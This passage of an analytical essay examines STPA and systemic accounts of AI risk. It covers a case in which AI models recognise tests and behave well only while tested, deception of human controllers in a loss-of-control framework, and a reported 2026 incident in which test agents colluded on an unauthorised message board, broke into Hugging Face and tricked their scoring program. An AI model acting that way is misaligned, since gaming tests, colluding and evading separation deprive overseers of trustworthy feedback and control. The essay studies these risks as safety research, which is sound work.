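These cases show that a model's surroundings can cause harm, but they can't show that an analyst using STPA would have predicted it, because Dobbe already knew how each case had ended. Dobbe also thought it naive to expect system safety methods to transfer easily to AI, because its flexibility makes it hard to formulate process models and control structures.

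In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) responded to the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts. He welcomed the report's mention of system safety but complained that its summary left the subject out. He thought most work on AI safety confused safety with the reliability of a model, and he called safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. That last claim goes too far, because some measures help across many uses even though a developer can't make a model safe for every use.

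Other researchers have since applied STPA to the most capable AI systems. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysed one scenario and found causal factors that unstructured analysis may miss. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, studied how people could lose control of AI by listing how an AI might cause each part of a control loop to fail. For example, the people in charge may overestimate what the AI can do, react too slowly, or depend on it so much that they are unwilling to switch it off.

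Barrett and colleagues tried their list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to scan chats for bomb threats. They found it easy to use, and many of its entries applied. This is a weak test, since the same people wrote the list and invented the case. They also studied only one simple loop, in which a human controls a system that contains an AI, and only during operation. They left out regulators, AI systems that modify themselves, and interactions between several AI agents. The last omission matters because STPA is meant to handle interactions between components well.

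### How well does STPA work elsewhere?

The best evidence comes from other industries, and Thomas co-wrote much of it. In a blind study that MIT dates to August 2022, Faisal Jamal, Kamran Arif, Arooba Arooj and Thomas compared STPA with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), an older method in which a team searches a design for deviations, such as too much flow or none. Two expert teams analysed the same real system, one with each method. Flaws in the system had already led to a costly incident, but neither team knew this. The STPA team identified dangerous behaviour by people and automation that the HAZOP team missed, and its recommendations would have prevented the incident.

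The blind design rules out hindsight, which is a problem for most accident studies. But the study used only one system and one team per method, so the STPA team may simply have been more skilled. MIT's summary also omits the number of flaws each team found and the number of false alarms.

Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) describe a larger trial in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*. The participants were about 20 experts from the aviation authorities of the United States, Europe and Brazil, the United Nations aviation agency and NASA. They learned STPA and tried it on real aircraft systems that had already passed standard safety assessments. The organisers then showed them problems that had come up in service, which showed that the participants had found real flaws that professional teams using standard methods had missed.

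In a survey at the end, more than two-thirds of the participants agreed on every question. All the participants thought STPA added something to current practice. Most believed it would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current methods. That opinion is weaker evidence, since they all knew that two of these airliners had crashed after automation pushed the nose down. The participants were experts but did not speak for their agencies, and they did not take an aircraft through full certification. Van Houdt works for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which sponsored the project.

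Thomas also co-wrote a 2021 study in which staff of the US nuclear regulator used STPA to find design flaws that other teams had missed. The staff considered it a suitable complement to their existing methods. Aircraft makers are using it in a similar way. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) gives guidance on using STPA alongside the standard assessments.

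Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in its services. The analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the start. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, from a Norwegian university archive, favours STPA over Functional Hazard Analysis for systems that depend on software. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (2023), a Finnish comparison of STPA with HAZOP, is more balanced, crediting STPA with a clear syntax and a useful model of the system, and HAZOP with established tools and standards.

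Based on these studies, STPA probably finds hazards that other methods miss, especially where people and software interact. The studies do not show how many hazards STPA itself misses, or whether organisations that adopt it have fewer accidents.

### Hazards without probabilities

STPA produces a list of hazards and their possible causes, but no probabilities. The list can be long. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) examined plans for air taxis in the United Kingdom and found 317 unsafe control actions. The study had to add a way to rank these before it could continue, and then analysed the 110 with the highest priority. This produced 432 requirements, which the study cut to 124. Of those, 56 were missing from existing aviation rules and procedures.

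Supporters of STPA answer that probabilities for new technology are often guesses. In a 2021 MIT thesis, Dro Gregorian and Sam Yoo proposed ranking hazards by how effectively engineers can mitigate them instead of how likely they seem. Dobbe objects that a low probability of error is not a guarantee. He also thinks a model's objective combines many different dangers in one number without describing any of them.

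This is a good reason not to rely on probabilities alone, but engineers still need them for many decisions about AI. Suppose 100 of 1,000 infants develop sepsis. At one setting, the alarm catches 90 and gives 180 false alarms. At a stricter setting, it catches 70 and gives 45 false alarms. STPA gives the same two hazards at both settings, a missed infection and a false alarm. To choose a setting, the hospital needs the error rates and a judgement about how bad each error is. Unlike the failure rate of a new aircraft, these error rates can often be estimated before deployment by running the model on past cases.

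Counting unsafe control actions does not show which design would have more accidents. In 2016, Thomas and Megan France compared four designs for automated parking and found 50% more unsafe control actions in the highly automated ones. Automation had reduced the impact of some driver errors and introduced new ones.

### Diagrams and requirements

The results also depend on who does the analysis. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded analysis that had disappointed its sponsor even though the team was very talented. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend that every team include a facilitator, who typically needs years of experience with large STPA projects. Few people are likely to have that experience and also know machine learning well.

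Rismani and colleagues add that analysts' values affect what they include. Describing every relationship as control and feedback also makes it hard to represent people who decide things together or influence each other informally. To address these problems, the researchers propose an industry standard for what a good analysis should contain. Analysts can use a standard to find missing steps, but they still have to judge which relationships matter in a particular company.

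A more basic difficulty is that STPA requires someone to state what the system must and must not do. An engineer could write a rule about two flows for the chemical reactor, but it is much harder to write one that stops an image generator from reducing creative diversity. Developers choose a model's design and training data, but as Rismani and colleagues note, they do not control what it learns and sometimes do not understand it. Dobbe considers large language models unsafe by design, partly because it is hard to set reasonable safety requirements for them.

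Supporters of STPA would put many of the constraints outside the model. A hospital can require a clinician to confirm every diagnosis, whatever the model has learned. This works if someone can recognise a bad output in time. It helps less if the check is a learned filter, since the same difficulty applies to the filter. Dobbe's other answer is that if nobody can state the constraints, this may be a reason not to use AI for the task.

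### An AI that models its controllers

In Leveson's account, the controller has a model of the process it controls. When that process is an advanced AI, it might also have a model of its controllers and behave differently when it expects people to check its work. A chemical reactor has no such model, so its temperature does not depend on whether its operators are watching.

Feedback from a test can be much less informative if AI models recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a harmful goal, and that a test catches 80 of them and passes all the others. Then 920 models pass, and about 2% of these are harmful. If the harmful models all recognise the test and behave well, all 1,000 pass and 10% are harmful, the same share as before the test, so the controller learns nothing from the result.

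Barrett and colleagues include this possibility in their framework. The controlled process can contain an AI with its own model of the human controller, and they list deception among the reasons the controller's process model may be wrong. STPA can represent the problem, but it can't predict what the AI will do, which depends on the AI's goals and what it expects its controllers to do. Analysing that would require something closer to game theory, in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. Barrett and colleagues state that their framework does not try to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the intended goals.

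Barrett and colleagues defend the use of STPA by comparing AI with people. Employees also understand their managers and sometimes deceive them, and analysts have applied STPA to organisations in which one chief executive controls thousands of people. They concede that AI may differ in speed and in the scale at which it could deceive. Another difference is that a chief executive can rely on some employees to report others, whereas copies of one AI model may all share the same goal.

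Their other reply is that STPA could be useful even if nobody can control a very advanced AI, because designers who try to draw a control structure may discover this and decide not to build the system. Rismani and colleagues similarly suggest using STPA to find where people lack control. But a diagram can look complete even if the controls would not work. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework applies to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general, and note that there can be no evidence yet that it does.

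## Do systemic and sociotechnical accounts of AI risk rest on systems theory?

Many writers on AI risk describe dangers beyond the individual model as complex, sociotechnical, structural or systemic. These terms belong to four accounts with different origins. Leveson's work shaped the account of complex risks and part of the sociotechnical account, and none of the four builds directly on Bertalanffy.

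| Account | What it claims | Where its main ideas come from |
|---|---|---|
| Complex systems | Accidents have many interacting causes, so safety research should be varied | Complexity science, Perrow, Leveson |
| Sociotechnical | Whether a model does harm depends on the people and institutions around it | Philosophy of technology, workplace studies and, in one version, Leveson |
| Structural risk | AI can do harm by changing incentives, even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it | Social science |
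| "Systemic risk" in EU law | The most capable general-purpose models could do harm on a large scale | A legal definition based on capability and reach |

### Complex systems

Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, treats AI systems and the societies that use them as complex systems. These behave in surprising ways, and studying their components in isolation does not explain them. Attempts to improve them often have unintended side effects.

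Proponents of this account reject the search for a single root cause. Smoking raises the rate of cancer, though we often can't prove that it caused a particular case. They argue that pressure to release products quickly, small safety budgets and a poor safety culture similarly make an AI disaster more likely, even if nobody can trace a specific event to any of them. They take their list of factors from Perrow, Leveson, and Todd La Porte's studies of organisations that rarely have accidents.

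They conclude that researchers should not have to explain in a few causal steps how their work prevents a catastrophe, and that the field should spread its effort over many approaches. One argument for this models safety as a product of factors. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is a technical factor of 0.9 times an organisational factor of 0.5, or 0.45. Perfecting the technology raises it only to 0.5, while improving the organisation to 0.7 raises it to 0.63. But if the technical factor is 0.1 and the organisational one 0.9, perfecting the organisation raises the chance only from 0.09 to 0.1. In this model, work on the weakest factor helps most, so the argument supports a broad spread of research only if nobody knows which factor is weakest.

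Some of the account's lessons come from *The Systems Bible*, a partly humorous book by John Gall. One lesson is that systems develop their own goals as soon as they exist, which proponents connect with the worry that AI models will seek power. In Bertalanffy's terms, this connection is an analogy, because nobody has shown that one law governs both bureaucracies and neural networks. Hendrycks's reading list includes Gall's book and Donella Meadows's introduction to systems thinking, but nothing by Bertalanffy or Leveson.

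### Sociotechnical evaluation

In writing on AI, "sociotechnical" covers much more than the workplaces that the Tavistock researchers studied. In *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, the introduction to a special issue of *Minds and Machines*, Kudina and van de Poel (2024) describe a sociotechnical system as technologies, people and institutions that work together towards a shared goal. They use "institutions" to mean rules, from laws to habits. AI adds two elements: artificial agents that adapt to their surroundings, and technical rules for how these agents interact.

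Kudina and van de Poel give the example of an algorithm that looks for welfare fraud. Even if it meets a well-chosen standard of fairness, citizens may still be treated unfairly if officials can't overrule it or there is no way to appeal. They therefore want designers to work on the rules around an algorithm as well as the algorithm itself. The example fits their definition poorly, since a fraud office and the people it wrongly accuses hardly share a goal. Bertalanffy's definition, which requires only interaction, would fit better, but Kudina and van de Poel cite neither him nor Leveson. They do cite a history of sociotechnical design by Enid Mumford, which links them indirectly to the Tavistock Institute.

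A second version of the account cites Leveson directly. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) credits her with the claim that technical and social components together determine whether a risk leads to harm. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, propose evaluating AI at three levels. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often a model makes false statements. A study of human interaction examines whether users believe them. An evaluation of systemic impact might examine whether trust in the news media falls.

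Each of the three levels in Weidinger and colleagues' framework adds context, and researchers can study all three at once. Unlike the levels in STAMP, they do not constrain one another. Weidinger and colleagues thus adopt Leveson's reason for looking beyond components, but not her control structure.

They also collected the safety evaluations that researchers had applied to generative AI by October 2023. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, report that 85.6% of these tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, extended the search to December 2023, covered more than 200 evaluations and found the same concentration on models.

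Newer surveys sort evaluations differently, so they can't show whether those shares have changed. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found that 81% of 210 safety benchmarks tested only risks that researchers already understood, and that two looked for entirely unforeseen ones. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored reports from 0 to 3 on how fully they described social impacts such as bias and energy use. Reports that developers published with 186 models averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The study excluded effects on society as a whole because these depend on how people use a model.

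According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), when people do take part in safety tests, they mostly rate a model's outputs instead of using the model themselves. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) adopts the distinction between the three levels and tries to measure how models affect their users' health, psychology and social lives.

Yu and colleagues show why context matters with a calculation for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. They multiply the share of harmful requests that the model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. The model refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 84.8% of sexual ones, which looks like a modest difference. But hateful requests made up 0.14% of conversations and sexual ones 5.93%. By their formula, the model would answer about 7 hateful requests in every 100,000 and about 900 sexual ones. (Their table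 gives 120 for the latter, which does not follow from their own figures.)

Sociotechnical researchers also disagree about this kind of calculation. Yu and colleagues want safety tests to estimate probabilities and severity, whereas Leveson's method deliberately does not use probabilities.

### Structural risk and gradual disempowerment

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, introduced the idea of structural risk. Other analysts had divided AI risks into accidents and misuse, both of which focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to include the incentives that come earlier. They took the word "structure" from social scientists, who contrast it with the "agency" of individuals. They mention neither Bertalanffy nor Leveson.

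They distinguish two directions of influence. AI can change a structure, for example by helping one country find another's nuclear submarines. The second country might then strike first in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate, even if every AI system worked correctly. Structures can also make AI more dangerous. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian it had detected early enough to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

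This closely resembles Rasmussen's account of how cost pressure pushes organisations towards accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not cite him, however, and the resemblance alone does not show that they borrowed from him. They recommend bringing social scientists and historians into AI policy and creating shared rules, because one careful company or country may not be able to reduce a risk that comes from competition.

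Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop a more detailed argument of this kind, in which people lose control of society without any sudden takeover by AI. It has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now produce results that suit people fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because companies and governments need their work.
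3. If AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from AI can, for example, use the money to lobby against regulation.
6. If all the systems drift together, people may lose the power to influence them, and eventually even to secure food and shelter.

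They support the second step with the example of states funded by oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. The example also shows why obvious remedies may fail. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

Kulveit and colleagues write no equations, and their reference list includes neither Bertalanffy nor Leveson, but their argument can be put in terms of Bertalanffy's two coupled elements. One quantity measures how far the economy has drifted from what people want, and the other measures how far the state has. With the values from the earlier example, −2 for each one's self-correction and 1 for the coupling, a disturbance dies away. If AI weakens the self-correction to −0.5, the λs become 0.5 and −1.5, and the same disturbance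 grows. The third step can therefore destabilise the pair even if the coupling in the fifth stays the same.

The sign of the coupling matters too. If a drifting economy led voters to make the state more responsive, while a drifting state still harmed the economy, the two influences would have opposite signs, and the disturbance would die away however strong the influences were. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such checks can reverse, as when the tobacco industry used its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes. This shows that runaway drift is possible, but its likelihood depends on the strengths of these influences, which they do not estimate.

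*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is questionable, because an economy in which most people can no longer buy much might also stop paying for new data centres. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI companies could increasingly sell to each other.

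They propose measuring the drift, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and how many major company decisions AI makes. They also suggest limits on AI's autonomy, taxes on its revenue and faster democratic procedures, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### "Systemic risk" in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses "systemic risk" in a narrower sense. Article 3 ties it to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread widely from a model to the products and services that use it.

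Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if technical tests show such capabilities or if the European Commission designates it. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can contest this. Apollo Research (2024), a company that tests AI models, complained that nobody had specified these capabilities, so evaluators had to guess which tests would identify them.

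Laws rarely cite theorists, so the absence of Bertalanffy and Leveson from the Act proves little, and the content of the rule is better evidence. The presumption is based on training computation, which is a property of a single model and which officials can know before anyone uses it. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations meets the presumption even if it has few users, but a thousand smaller models that interact dangerously may each fall below the threshold. The definition mentions reach and spread, which concern society, but it doesn't include feedback or interactions between models. The Act requires developers of models that meet the definition to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are sensible for a powerful model, and they don't depend on systems theory.

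### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary under the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments were involved in this communication and worked together to trick the program that scored their test. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) puts the number who coordinated the attack at roughly 700 and reports that they pursued goals they could not have achieved individually.

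The investigators did not describe the attack in terms of STAMP, but it fits the model well. The attack was emergent in Bertalanffy's sense, since it depended on relations between the agents. Keeping the agents separate was a safety constraint that OpenAI failed to enforce. An analyst using STAMP would ask who was responsible for enforcing it, what feedback would have revealed the message board, and who could have stopped the test.

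Tests of single agents can miss a problem that is likely to appear in a large group. Suppose that each agent, independently, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to cheat. A hundred separate tests would miss the problem about 90% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents finds a way to cheat is about 70%. If the agents share a message board, all of them can use the discovery, which would stay with the agent that made it if they were isolated.

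This analysis does not explain why the agents wanted to cheat, or why some who used the board did not join the attack. The answers probably lie in how OpenAI trained the models. To separate the effect of training from that of a shared channel, researchers could run the same model with and without the channel, and then give different models the same channel. A commenter on the report's page on the forum LessWrong objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind 95% of the activity and apparently could not run such experiments. Enforcing the separation between agents would help whatever their motives, but agents that still want to cheat may look for another way to communicate.

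### Objections

Some critics think these accounts are too loose to be proved wrong, because if every accident has technical, human and organisational causes, no accident can count against the theory. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which defends the idea of structural risk, concedes that the category would have vague boundaries if it meant risks with especially important structural causes. The Uber crash, for instance, could count as a structural risk under that definition, but it was also an accident.

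*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on Leveson, offers a partial answer. In her tradition, a safety claim is that a system will avoid losses in every state its analysts foresaw, so a single counterexample refutes it. This makes claims about a particular hospital or car testable, but not the general thesis that risk comes from interactions. *The Missing Variable* (2025) tries to make the idea more precise by adding a variable for sociotechnical alignment to the standard formula for risk. That would help only if analysts could measure the variable before an accident, because the formula would fit any outcome if they lowered the variable's value after each accident.

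The claim that capability tests are insufficient is easier to check. Researchers could compare models' scores with the harm that follows in different hospitals or schools. If the scores predicted harm equally well everywhere, context would matter less than Weidinger and colleagues think.

A second objection is that "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarks in a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. By contrast, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

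However, a structural explanation can also add to the list of responsible people. In the Uber case, the list includes the engineers who switched off the brake, the managers who put them under pressure, and regulators who could have changed the incentives. *Unsafe at any AUC* similarly argues that bad decisions lead to accidents only when the system's structure allows it. If so, whoever designed that structure is partly responsible. One paper in the special issue, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and colleagues, tries to find gaps in responsibility for self-driving cars by tracing how far each person was involved in a decision.

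The objection is stronger when responsibility moves to people who cannot act on it. Weidinger and Isaac assign capability tests mainly to AI developers and the assessment of systemic impact mainly to outside groups. But Reuel and colleagues found that only developers can authoritatively report some of the necessary facts, such as costs and the working conditions of content moderators. They also found that only 8% of developers' reports covered those conditions. One developer told them that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. Giving outside groups the duty to assess systemic impact therefore achieves little unless someone also makes developers share the data.

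The last worry is that systemic accounts distract from what a single misaligned model could do. Dobbe argues that engineers can design safety only into a whole system, not into a model alone. Kulveit and colleagues add that society could drift out of human control even if every AI followed its instructions. Both claims may be true, but they show only that aligning models is not enough. If a model has harmful goals and can defeat the controls around it, better institutions may not stop it.

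How to divide effort between the two therefore depends partly on timing. Regulation is slow, as Rasmussen noted, so someone who expects a model capable of seizing power within three years has good reason to work on the model first. But some organisational measures are much faster than legislation. For example, a company can check today whether the agents it is testing can communicate with each other.
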